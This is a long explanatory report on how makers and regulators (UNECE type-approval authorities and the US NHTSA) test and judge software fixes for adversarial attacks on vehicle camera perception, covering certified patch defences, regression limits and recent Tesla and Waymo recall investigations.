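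Some defences look for objects that behave implausibly. PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement fits its label, so a "person" moving at 40 mph is suspicious. PhySense also considers the object's fixed features and its interactions with other objects, and tries to correct labels that do not fit. The ControlLoc attack got past PercepGuard in 98.8% of cases and past PhySense in 89.16%. Both defences check for misidentified objects, but ControlLoc changes an object's apparent position. Ma and colleagues did not need to redesign the attack to evade them, because the attacked car still looks like a car and appears to move like one. A maker using such a check should state which errors would trigger it, and a tester should then look for harmful errors that would not.

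The team could not use a third check, VOGUES, because it raised false alarms in 95% of ordinary scenes. Its designers had tested it on tracking one object at a time, and it often matched the wrong objects when a scene contained several.

Comparing camera data with another sensor's data works better if the other sensor has a different weakness. In Apollo's fusion software, the ControlLoc attack succeeded 76.8% of the time when the camera was the main sensor. When lidar was the main sensor, it could often correct the error, though Ma and colleagues give no rate. An adaptive test would also have to attack the lidar, as Cao and colleagues did with objects shaped to fool both sensors.

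A second camera is less independent. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) altered a stop sign in a simulator and drove a car towards it at 85 km/h. The car normally stopped about 4 metres before the sign, but it overshot the altered one by about 10 metres. With a side camera that triggered full braking when it detected the sign, the car stopped 3 metres before it. With braking based on speed and estimated distance, it stopped 7 metres before. In a later test with both measures active, the attack still had an effect, as the car began braking 25.6 metres from an altered sign, compared with 36 metres from a normal one in the same place. The attack was also not designed to fool the side camera, which looks at the same altered sign and could miss it too.

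The rule for combining sensors affects hiding and appearing attacks differently. Let each sensor miss a real object with probability *m* and report a false one with probability *f*, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an object, the rates become

$$P_{\text{miss}} = m^2, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-(1-f)^2 \approx 2f$$

With *m* = 10% and *f* = 1%, misses fall to 1% and false reports rise to about 2%. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, false reports fall to 0.01%, but misses rise to 19%. These gains disappear if one attack fools both sensors, because their errors are no longer independent. A retest should therefore include an attack designed to fool both.

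### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output for certain images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides this guarantee against adversarial patches by covering parts of the image. The method works with any image classifier, and the proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

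PatchCleanser needs a set of masks such that at least one completely covers the adversarial patch, wherever it is in the image. For an image of five by five pixels and a patch of up to two by two, four masks of three by three pixels are enough, one in each corner. The left masks cover columns 1–3 and the right masks cover columns 3–5, so a patch two pixels wide fits within one range or the other. The top and bottom masks cover the rows in the same way.

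The tester starts with a clean picture of a stop sign and classifies it with every pair of masks, counting the same mask twice as a pair. That gives ten versions of the picture. If the classifier answers "stop" for all ten, the picture is certified. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) builds on this condition, which in symbols is:

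$$F(x \odot m_1 \odot m_2) = y \quad \text{for all } m_1, m_2 \in M$$

*F* is the classifier, *x* is the picture, *y* is its correct label, *M* is the set of masks, and ⊙ means that the masks blank out the pixels they cover.

Now the attacker puts an adversarial patch in the top right corner. The software applies each mask once. The top right mask covers the whole patch, so the answer with that mask is "stop", as in the clean test. The attacker may control the other three answers. If all four answers are "stop", the software outputs "stop". Otherwise, it finds the most common answer and examines each mask that produced a different one. It adds each possible second mask in turn and keeps the first mask's answer only if it never changes.

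- If the other three masks all give "yield", then "stop" is the minority answer. With the top right mask in place, adding any second mask still gives "stop", because the picture contains no attacked pixels. The software accepts "stop".
- If only the top left mask gives "yield", that is the minority answer. Adding the top right mask removes the adversarial patch and changes the answer to "stop", so the software rejects "yield". With no minority answer left, it outputs the majority answer, "stop".

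A false minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks always removes the adversarial patch. A false majority answer cannot be the final result either, because the correct minority answer passes the second round. So the attacker cannot change the result for this picture, whatever he prints in the two-by-two square.

On a standard set of photographs with 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. It certified 62.1% against any attack confined to one square covering 2% of the pixels. Some of the remaining images may also withstand such an attack, so 62.1% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Xiang and colleagues can certify only images whose correct labels are known, so the percentage is an estimate of how well the defence will work in use, not a guarantee that it will classify a particular new image on the road correctly.

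The proof doesn't apply to patches over the size limit. In the five-by-five example, a pattern three pixels wide in the middle would extend beyond every mask. A square patch with 2% of an image's area has sides 14% as long as the image's, or about 11 cm if a stop sign 76 cm wide fills the picture. McAfee's two-inch strip of tape would have been small enough, but several stickers spread across the sign would not. Xiang and colleagues also analyse other shapes and two adversarial patches at once, which require separate sets of masks and certified rates.

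Certifying a classifier guarantees only the label of a sign that has already been found. The guarantee does not cover the sign's distance, so it could not rule out an attack like ControlLoc, which changes where an object is detected. DetectorGuard extends certification to detectors. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it proves for certain objects that no adversarial patch within the threat model can hide them, and it lowers performance on clean images by less than 1%. The proof covers only hiding attacks, so a maker would need separate evidence that a fix stops appearing attacks.

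None of these proofs covers a projection across the whole scene, false lidar returns, camera movement or the decision to brake. Ma and colleagues point out that no certified defence covers a car's whole perception pipeline and that most are too slow for real-time use. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, a method of attacking certified defences. A correct proof holds within its assumptions, so such an attack has to violate them, for example by making a larger change than the proof allows. When a maker cites a certificate, a reviewer should ask what size, shape and number of adversarial patches it covers, which task it applies to, and what share of relevant road images were certified.

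### Side effects and regression tests

A fix can make ordinary driving worse. After the mixed training by Chen and colleagues, Supercombo underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres ahead by an average of 43 metres when the image contained random noise. A car at 70 metres would have seemed to be 27 metres away, close enough to cause hard braking. Before the training, the model's error under the same noise was 0.14 metres. The retrained model's error at this range stayed below 1.5 metres under the three deliberate attacks, so the 43-metre result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. But random noise resembles what a camera produces in the dark, and an engineer who tested only attacks, or only short distances, would have missed the problem.

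A regression test that replays recorded drives should list repaired and new errors separately. An update that reduces misread signs from 100 to 90 out of 10,000 may have repaired 60 errors and introduced 50. If most of the new errors involve faded signs at dusk, some drivers are worse off even though the total fell.

False braking needs its own limit per hour of driving, because a false alarm rate that is low per frame can still mean frequent alarms. At 20 frames per second, an attack detector that raises a false alarm in one frame out of 100,000 would do so about every 83 minutes. Attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm in daily use would be false, so even a small error rate matters more to most drivers than the attack does. If the maker's limit is one false braking event per 10,000 hours, the maker needs about 30,000 hours of recorded driving without one to support the claim with 95%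 confidence. A large fleet can collect that many hours quickly, which is impossible on a test track.

### When to release the fix

A maker can combine the attack results and the regression tests in one rule. Let *W* be the worst-case attack success rate and *e_j* the error rate in category *j* of ordinary driving, such as clean signs missed or false braking per hour. The weakness counts as closed if

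$$W_{\text{new}} \le w \quad \text{and} \quad e_{j,\text{new}} - e_{j,\text{old}} \le r_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

The tester must set the limits *w* and *r_j* before anyone sees the results, and the measured values need a margin that accounts for the number of runs. Each category has its own limit, so a large gain on attacked signs cannot offset more false braking. The tester should measure *W* separately for hiding and appearing attacks and publish the search effort. Even a thorough search can miss the best attack, so the true *W* may be higher than the measured one.

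Whether to release the update is a separate decision. If the update passes every regression limit and clearly lowers *W* without reaching *w*, the maker should release it as a partial fix, because withholding it would leave cars on the road with the worse version. To compare the two versions, the maker also needs to run an adaptive attack designed for the old version, with the same search effort. In the invented fix notice, an adaptive attack still worked in 22% of approaches after the update. If the limit *w* were 5%, the maker should install this update in its cars and keep the report open.

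The maker is well placed to propose the limits because it has the driving data and knows which errors its brakes or driver warnings can compensate for. But it also has a reason to set *w* at whatever the finished update achieves. A regulator has no such reason and can apply the same limit to competing cars, though a single *w* for all of them would be crude, because a higher rate is tolerable for a dashboard display that shows a wrong speed limit than for a driverless taxi that acts on it.

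The case for having someone other than the maker set limits is strongest where a failure can harm people who did not buy the car, such as the driver behind when it brakes for nothing. A regulator could reasonably set the maximum for false braking and missed pedestrians, and the maker could set limits on failures that mainly affect its own customers, such as how often the dashboard fails to display a sign. Someone other than the team that built the fix should carry out the adaptive attack. The researchers who reported the weakness are good candidates because they already know how to exploit it, but they also have an interest in the result, so an independent laboratory should repeat their best attack.

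## What type-approval authorities check

Type approval is an authority's official permission to sell a vehicle model. The EU uses this system, and so do many other countries that apply the vehicle regulations of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The two regulations that matter for a perception fix are UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cyber security, and *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers software updates.

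Suppose researchers publicly show that a sticker makes a car miss stop signs. The maker retrains its sign detector and sends the update over the air to cars already approved. Neither regulation sets a maximum attack success rate or requires the authority to repeat the researchers' attack. How closely the authority looks at the update depends largely on whether the maker treats the sticker as a cyber security risk and whether it decides the update affects an approval.

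### The checks before sale

A carmaker normally needs a certificate for its cyber security management system before it can get a car approved under Regulation 155. The system is the set of processes the maker uses to find and treat risks, from development until the last car of that type is taken out of use. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check at any time that the maker still meets the requirements.

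The authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, then examines the vehicle type. It checks documents to verify that the maker has assessed the risks, taken measures against them and recorded the test results. It also tests a vehicle to verify that it has the documented measures. These tests cover only a sample of the risks, chosen mainly from those rated high in the maker's own risk assessment. If the maker left stickers on signs out of that assessment or rated them low, the authority is unlikely to test the car with a stickered sign. It may sample other risks too, but someone there would have to think of testing for stickers.

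The maker must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures before approval, and the authority must refuse approval if the maker has not done so. The regulation doesn't define "sufficient" by a number of runs, a success rate or an attacker's level of knowledge, so each authority needs its own criteria.

Italy's transport ministry, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, published its criteria in a guide, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). The guide allows up to three days for reviewing the documents, three for an on-site assessment and two for repeating tests on the vehicle. The testers work with the maker and normally bring in outside experts. They score each checklist item 0, 1 or 2, and the vehicle passes if the average is at least 1.7, no item scores 0 and the repeated tests go well. On a 20-item checklist, a vehicle could score 1 on up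 to six items and still pass.

Two days would be enough to retest one sticker carefully, but the team must fit every cyber security test in the sample into that time. Designing an adaptive attack would probably take longer than two days. The team's cyber security expert must have five years' experience in a testing organisation and at least 40 hours of training on Regulation 155 and a related engineering standard. The Italian ministry's minimum qualifications do not include machine learning, so the outside experts would have to supply that knowledge.

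The British Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance, *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, describes both regulations as audit-based. Makers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. An audit can reveal that a maker has nobody responsible for reports from outside researchers, which a test with adversarial stickers would not. It reveals much less about how a particular neural network behaves.

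An authority could introduce a stricter test under the existing rules. Regulation 155 requires each authority to share its methods and minimum performance levels with the others through a UN database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval based on them. The others can comment, and a UN working party settles disagreements by adopting a common interpretation that all must follow. An authority could propose, for example, that sufficient testing of a sign detector must include 59 approaches to a sign in which an adaptive attack never succeeds.

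### Does a sticker count as a cyber threat?

Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists threats that every maker has to consider. Most concern servers, wireless messages, software updates, stolen data or unauthorised access to the car's electronics. No entry mentions altered road signs or images designed to fool a learned model. The closest entries are these:

| Entry | Threat | Listed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
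| 6.1 | Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Apply security controls to systems with remote access |
| 20.4 | Falsifying driving data such as mileage or speed | Control access, and possibly compare data from different sources |
| 32.1 | Manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

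Entry 6.1 covers information from untrusted sources, which includes road signs, but it is about communication channels, and a sign has no digital signature for the car to verify. Entry 16.3 mentions sensors, but under a heading about the car's external connections. Entry 32.1 is the best match because its example of a magnet, like a sticker, changes what a working sensor measures without altering the car's software. But the listed countermeasure doesn't help against someone who puts a sticker on a sign and never touches the car. Only the suggestion to compare data from different sources resembles a defence against perception attacks, and it appears beside entries about falsified records.

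Makers must look beyond the list, however, because paragraph 7.3.3 requires an exhaustive risk assessment that also considers "any other relevant risk". Regulation 155 defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit. A sticker that makes a car run a stop sign fits both definitions. The annex also directs makers to consider whether an attack could affect the safe operation of the vehicle. Its examples of standards that assessors should know include ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of sensors and algorithms that are working as designed.

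The argument against treating sticker attacks as a cyber security matter rests on paragraph 2.2 of the regulation, which defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker changes the sign, while the camera and computer still work as built. The regulation never defines "cyber", but nearly all its countermeasures concern access, messages and code, which suggests that its drafters had break-ins in mind. Snow or dirt on a sign can cause the same error as a sticker, and neither would be called a cyber threat. A maker could reasonably conclude that the problem belongs under the safety rules for the function concerned. Tesla and Mobileye took a similar position in their replies to researchers.

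The broader reading is more convincing for deliberate attacks. The definition covers vehicles "and their functions", and an attacker who designs a pattern for a particular detector is exploiting an electronic system, even from the roadside. The comparison with snow shows that the same weakness also matters for ordinary safety, but that is no reason to leave it out of a security assessment. The magnet example is less decisive than it seems, because someone has to attach the magnet to the car. Flickering lamps and laser pulses fit the list more easily than stickers because their light disturbs the sensor itself. An authority might accept that entry 16.3 covers a laser aimed at a lidar but still have to argue with the maker over whether it covers a sticker.

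The UN also maintains an official interpretation document for Regulation 155, which a maker and an authority would consult in such a dispute. Countries have revised the document several times, and the Italian ministry drafted its criteria in light of an earlier version. In 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, the engineering body SAE International proposed new references to a cyber security standard and clearer rules on authenticating satellite navigation messages. All authorities have to issue approvals in line with a common interpretation.

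An explicit entry on stickers in Annex 5 would be firmer still, and the countries have amended the list quickly before. SAE's *UN R155* (2023) proposed changes to the examples of spoofed messages and warned that the annex could restrict vehicle design, depending on how authorities interpreted it. A formal proposal to revise the spoofing examples followed in April 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs, all 35 countries present for the vote supported it, and it took effect in January 2024. SAE's concern would also apply to an entry on stickers. If the annex paired the new threat with an unsuitable countermeasure, such as authenticating what the camera sees, makers would have to explain why they could not comply, though the regulation lets them use another appropriate measure when the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient.

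### From the demonstration to the yearly report

Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to monitor continually for attacks and vulnerabilities, including on cars already on the road, to keep the risk assessment current, and to assess whether existing measures still work against new threats. These duties begin to matter once researchers publish an adversarial sticker. A maker that had left stickers out of its original assessment could still argue that they fall outside the regulation, but it could hardly claim that it did not know about them.

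The monitoring has to include data and logs from vehicles. These can reveal a break-in, but a hiding attack leaves much less evidence, because a detector that misses a sign records no detection. The maker may learn of the weakness only from researchers or crash investigators.

A maker must mitigate a vulnerability "within a reasonable timeframe" if its own categorisation shows that the vulnerability requires a response. The regulation sets no fixed deadline, with good reason, since one could push a maker to release a retrained detector before finishing the regression tests. But without a deadline, a slow maker can always say that retraining takes time. An authority could ask for a schedule at the start and judge the maker by that.

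At least once a year, the maker reports the results of its monitoring to the authority and confirms that its mitigations are still effective. The authority must verify this information and, if necessary, require the maker to fix any measure that doesn't work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the management certificate, and the maker may then lose its approvals for the vehicle types concerned. How the authority can use these powers depends on what counts as an effective mitigation.

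The regulation defines a mitigation as a measure that reduces risk. The update in the invented fix notice reduces risk, so the maker could truthfully report it as an effective mitigation, even though an adaptive attack still works in 22% of approaches. An authority therefore needs to ask for the attack success rates, the number of runs and the effort spent searching for attacks, not only whether the mitigation works.

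A supplier may hold those figures. VCA notes that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and that they must show they manage the risks from their suppliers. They are therefore under pressure to get test results from the company that retrained the network. But Oberti, Abrate and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance*, point out that companies often don't disclose the complete vehicle architecture or share their threat analyses consistently, which makes it harder to assess a reported vulnerability. For approval, makers and suppliers must give the authority enough information for its checks, even when it is a trade secret, and the authority keeps it confidential. The authority could therefore see the model version and the attack results that a public notice would leave out.

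The authority that certified the maker's processes may also differ from the one that approved the car. Germany reported a case in which this caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and in March 2026 proposed that a single authority handle both the certification and the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK objected that this would have large consequences for makers that use several authorities, and suggested rules for exchanging information instead. In May, Germany, the UK, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on the requirements for authorities. In the stop-sign case, one authority could have the yearly report while another has the details of the detector.

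Older cars may fall outside these duties. According to VCA, the EU applied Regulation 155 to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to existing types from July 2024. The 2016 Teslas that misread McAfee's speed limit sign were built years before either date. For newer cars, the regulation applies until no vehicle of the type is in use, but the law on such long duties is not entirely settled. In 2026, GlobalAutoRegs listed a request for guidance on the legal basis for requirements in UN regulations that continue after production ends, and on which authority they address.

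### Does the update affect an approval?

The maker also has to take the new detector through its update process. Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instructions, so a retrained network is new software even if nobody changed a line of code. Before release, the maker must assess and record how the update affects the car. For the sign detector, the required assessment comes down to questions like these:

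| What the maker must assess | What this means for the sign detector |
|---|---|
| Links between the updated system and others | Does the same network also find pedestrians for emergency braking? |
| Changes to the parameters that define an approved system | Does an approval depend on a value that the update alters? |
| New or altered functions | Will the car now brake for signs that it used only to display? |
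| Whether old test results still cover the car | Would the approved braking system still pass with the new network? |
| Effects on other systems needed for safe driving | Does the car now brake more often for signs that aren't there? |

If the detector only displays stop signs on the dashboard, the maker may find that the update affects no approved system. The maker then records this assessment and releases the update. But the update may affect an approved system if the detector reads speed limit signs for speed-limit assistance, which the EU requires in new cars.

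The hardest case is a network whose output is also used for automatic emergency braking, which has its own UN regulation. The car passed its braking tests with the old parameters, and any retraining produces a network that has not been through those tests. Regulation 156 sets no threshold for how much a network may change. Seeking a new approval for every small change would be excessive, but retraining can have side effects, so the old results may no longer apply. It is therefore sensible to repeat the approval tests on the new version.

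The maker makes this decision first. If it finds that the update affects the braking approval, it goes to the authority responsible for that approval and may need an extension. If it wrongly finds no effect, the authority may not learn of the update until an audit. The records should at least allow an auditor to reconstruct the decision. For every update, the maker has to document:

- its purpose and the systems it may affect
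- which of those systems have type approval, and whether the update affects their requirements or parameters
- whether the maker sought an approval for it
- how and under what conditions the car can install it
- confirmation that installation will be safe and secure, and that the update passed verification and validation

Regulation 155 separately requires the maker to notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle type's cyber security performance or the documents supporting its approval. The authority can then accept that the vehicle type still complies, or carry out a further assessment and ask for another test report. The Italian ministry makes the same distinction and expects makers to report relevant changes without delay.

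A maker that listed adversarial stickers in its risk assessment would have to notify the authority of a fix, because the fix changes both the protection and the documents that describe it. A maker that never listed them could argue that it has nothing to notify, so the rule creates extra work for the more careful maker. The duty to keep the risk assessment current reduces this disparity, since a public demonstration of the attack should lead the less careful maker to add the threat and the documents that require notification.

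Regulation 156 also helps an authority find out which cars have the fix. The maker must list the target vehicles and record the configuration of any relevant approved system before and after the update. The maker can also use a software identification number, which links the software in a car to a particular approval. Anyone with suitable equipment can read this number through the diagnostic port. But under the original version of Regulation 156, the maker has to change the number only if the update leads to an extension or a new approval. If the maker decides that the retrained detector affects no approval, cars with the old and new networks can show the same number. The maker's register lists the individual software versions covered by each number. Authorities can ask to see it, but the regulation gives owners no such right.

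Before an update is installed, the maker must be able to tell owners its purpose and any changes to vehicle functions. Afterwards, the maker must be able to tell them whether it succeeded, meaning whether the software installed correctly. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state. An update that installs correctly triggers neither a failure notice nor this fallback, even if the car still misses the stop sign.

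The rules for updates after sale are changing. A newer series of amendments to Regulation 156 requires more use of software identification numbers. A question published in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* shows that in 2026 countries were still discussing which approvals need such a number when a maker updates cars on the road. A proposal from May 2026 would add software-update provisions to 13 UN regulations, including those on emergency braking and driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, makers would have to give testing organisations information about the hardware and software that affect a system's performance, and the responsible UN group may also develop a classification of updates. A category for retrained perception models would be useful because regulators could use it to specify which tests a maker has to repeat.

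### Who tests whether the fix works

Only the maker has to test every update. Regulation 156 requires the maker to have appropriate processes for verifying and validating software and to confirm that each update passed, but it does not prescribe what the tests must cover. The maker also has to record each update's purpose, so if that purpose was to resist adversarial stickers, an auditor can fairly ask whether the validation included tests with such stickers.

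When authorities approve a vehicle under Regulation 156, they test, by sampling, the measures in the maker's documents, such as protection against tampering with updates and recovery from a failed installation. These tests help to establish that the car receives genuine software and installs it safely, but a genuine update can still contain a detector that an adversarial sticker fools every time.

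Regulation 155 comes closer to testing whether a fix works, but it requires sufficient testing before type approval, and the fix arrives afterwards. Once a car is approved, the authority can check the fix mainly through the maker's yearly report and notification of a modification. Both work well only if the maker has accepted that an adversarial sticker is a cyber security risk. The authority could also test a car on its own initiative, since it may withdraw an approval if sample vehicles fail to comply. It would then need to show which requirement the car had failed, which is difficult if the requirement sets no limit on the attack's success rate.

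Authorities have good reason to leave most testing to makers. Makers release updates often, and an authority that repeated every test would keep cars on the worse version for longer. Makers also have recorded drives and simulators that the authority lacks. A single official sticker test might do harm if makers trained their detectors to pass it and buyers took the result as proof of general robustness.

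But this arrangement relies on makers to investigate weaknesses that some of them have publicly refused to recognise. An authority could partly reduce this reliance without testing every update. For any fix that affects braking or steering, it could require the success rates of the reported attack before and after the fix, the result of an adaptive attack, and the regression test results. It could then repeat a small sample of the tests itself, using a sticker from the original researchers and not telling the maker in advance which conditions it would choose. Under Regulation 155, an authority can already ask for a further test report when a modification affects cyber security, so the main obstacle is the lack of agreement that sticker attacks fall under that regulation.

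### Driverless cars, Britain and China

The car in this case has a driver who supervises it, while separate rules are being developed for driverless vehicles. In April 2026, the UN group on cyber security and software updates was reviewing the cyber and software requirements in the planned rules for automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The review gave the group a chance to name adversarial attacks explicitly in those requirements.

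For a car that a driver supervises, Regulation 156 matters more than the EU's rules on automated vehicles. The EU added it to the requirements for whole-vehicle approval and to the arrangements for ensuring that production continues to match the approved type. The recitals on EUR-Lex explain that it did so because an update may affect other approved systems in the vehicle, which is also the concern with a shared neural network. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, so it would not govern a sign detector in a supervised car. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) amended the EU's wider list of approval requirements, including those on automated valet parking in vehicles built in unlimited numbers, but it has little relevance to a missed stop sign on a public road.

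Britain's VCA assesses makers under both UN regulations, so it would ask a maker that brought it the stop-sign update the same questions about risk assessment and records. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate British authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles, so it does not apply to a car that a driver must supervise.

China has modelled mandatory national standards for vehicle cyber security and software updates on UN Regulations 155 and 156. Oberti and colleagues reported in 2024 that China planned to include these standards in its compulsory vehicle certification. Officials still had to work out how to treat certificates issued under the UN regulations and what resources the validation tests would need. If a maker could rely on its UN certificate, a European authority's decision to accept the sticker fix on the basis of documents might carry over to China. Separate validation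 tests could catch a fix that does not work, provided that they include the sticker.

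## How US regulators judge a software remedy

In the United States, a retrained sign detector needs no government approval before it reaches customers. Under self-certification, makers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve new technology in advance but investigates possible defects, a spokesperson said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). No federal standard limits how often an adversarial attack may succeed, so a maker can truthfully certify a car even if a sticker can fool its sign detector.

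Official checks may therefore not begin until a vehicle enters commercial service. Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 and told NHTSA that it had certified them. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of the technical data behind that certification on the same day.

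### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation can open a case in response to owners' complaints, crash reports, press coverage or a petition. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to a more thorough engineering analysis if the concern remains. The maker can file a recall at any stage, and most do before NHTSA orders one. In a software recall, the maker reports a safety defect and corrects it free of charge, often over the air. If NHTSA doubts the remedy worked, it can open another investigation, called a recall query.

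NHTSA can open a review without a crash. In September 2026, a petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits in school zones, and supplied three video links. NHTSA opened a review 16 days later, with four incidents and no crashes on file, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). A researcher with a video of a car running a stop sign with stickers on it could file a similar petition. The agency would still have to decide whether the weakness posed an unreasonable risk to safety.

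In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek demonstrated a conventional hack that took control of a Jeep through its internet connection. None of the three Tesla and Waymo cases below began with an adversarial attack on perception either, but in each one NHTSA had to judge whether new driving software had solved a problem. The three cases are a small part of NHTSA's work, so they can't show whether such an attack has ever led to an investigation or recall.

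### What the maker has to file

Manufacturers report recalls on a standard form that has no field for tests of the remedy. For example, Waymo's filing on its robotaxis' behavior around school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives the number of vehicles, the defect, the safety risk, the events that led to the recall, and the remedy.

Waymo explained that a software release had changed how its cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. The corrective update gave staying stopped priority over clearing the road. As evidence for the update, Waymo wrote only that it followed "successful validation", without giving the number of test scenarios, the failure rates before and after, or any regression test results.

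The maker then reports every quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy. In NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla reported 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles for its Autopilot recall, almost 99%. Few recalls that require a workshop visit could reach that rate. But the rate measures only installations, and would be the same if the update had no effect on crashes.

NHTSA can demand test results in an information request, which a maker has to answer. In 2026, the maximum penalty for not answering was $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A maker may therefore have to show its evidence, but usually after the update is on the road.

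### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla filed its Autopilot recall on 12 December 2023, after an investigation in which NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes where foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla usually tells researchers that an attentive driver can override an error, but NHTSA treated drivers' predictable inattention as part of the safety problem in this case.

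The remedy had five parts. Tesla enlarged the warnings, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and applied stricter attention checks when they drove off the highway near traffic signals and signs. It also began suspending drivers from Autopilot for one week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. Finally, it let drivers activate Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two, to reduce confusion about which functions were on.

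NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists crashes after the remedy and the agency's preliminary tests among the reasons. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla on 6 May, reports 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. The car hit something in its path in nine of them and lost grip in six. The other five happened after the driver had accidentally cancelled the steering function while cruise control stayed on.

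Twenty crashes could be a better or worse record than before, depending on how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asked for the weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the remedy. With these figures, it can compare the two groups' crash rates in the same weeks, when weather and traffic were similar. The comparison is imperfect because cars that missed an over-the-air update may differ from the rest in how or where people drive them.

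The agency also tested the remedy at its Vehicle Research and Test Center. With the camera covered (apparently the cabin camera that watches the driver), testers could not identify a difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. This was the closest NHTSA came in any of the three cases to the retest described earlier, because it compared both versions under the same condition. The result was preliminary and covered only one part of the remedy, so it didn't show that the other parts had failed.

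NHTSA was also concerned about whether the remedy would last. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new attention checks after releasing them. On cars already sold, the single-pull setting was off by default, and the testers found that a driver could change it while driving. Later retraining could similarly bring back a weakness that a perception fix had removed. To check for this, a regulator that approved one version would have to repeat the attack on later versions.

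Tesla had also released updates meant to reduce crashes on slippery roads and in high-speed turn lanes, but did not include them in the recall. NHTSA asked why, and requested the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update. The letter contained 17 requests, including one for internal communications about the recall. Answers were due on 1 July, and NHTSA later moved the deadline for some attachments to 4 September (NHTSA, 2024). It is unclear whether the agency has closed the query.

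### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

The second Tesla case is closer to a perception attack. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) relies only on cameras, so glare, fog or dust can stop it from detecting a vehicle ahead. It is meant to recognise when its view has degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 because Tesla had reported crashes. NHTSA sent its first questions on 5 November in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

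On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, having identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reported that FSD had failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or had given no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla had begun working on an update to the warning function in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed.

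Even if Tesla's analysis is right, that is a weak result for a fix. "Might have affected" covers anything from an earlier warning to a crash avoided, and six incidents would have happened much as they did. The analysis is a replay, so it also cannot show how the driver would have reacted to an earlier warning.

NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency's summary of this phase described reviews of crashes and of material from Tesla, but no vehicle tests of its own. In the next phase, it planned to examine how well the update worked and to analyse six more recent incidents (NHTSA, 2026). The new investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

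NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests and is the most detailed public example of what a US regulator can ask about a learned model. For two versions of Tesla's failsafe software, investigators asked for the size of the training, validation and test datasets, and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. They also asked for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe, which would let them see what Tesla had trained the software to recognise.

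They asked how often each version was right and wrong, in four counts: degraded views that it recognised (*TP*), degraded views that it missed (*FN*), false alarms (*FP*) and clear views that it correctly left alone (*TN*). From these, anyone can calculate two rates:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

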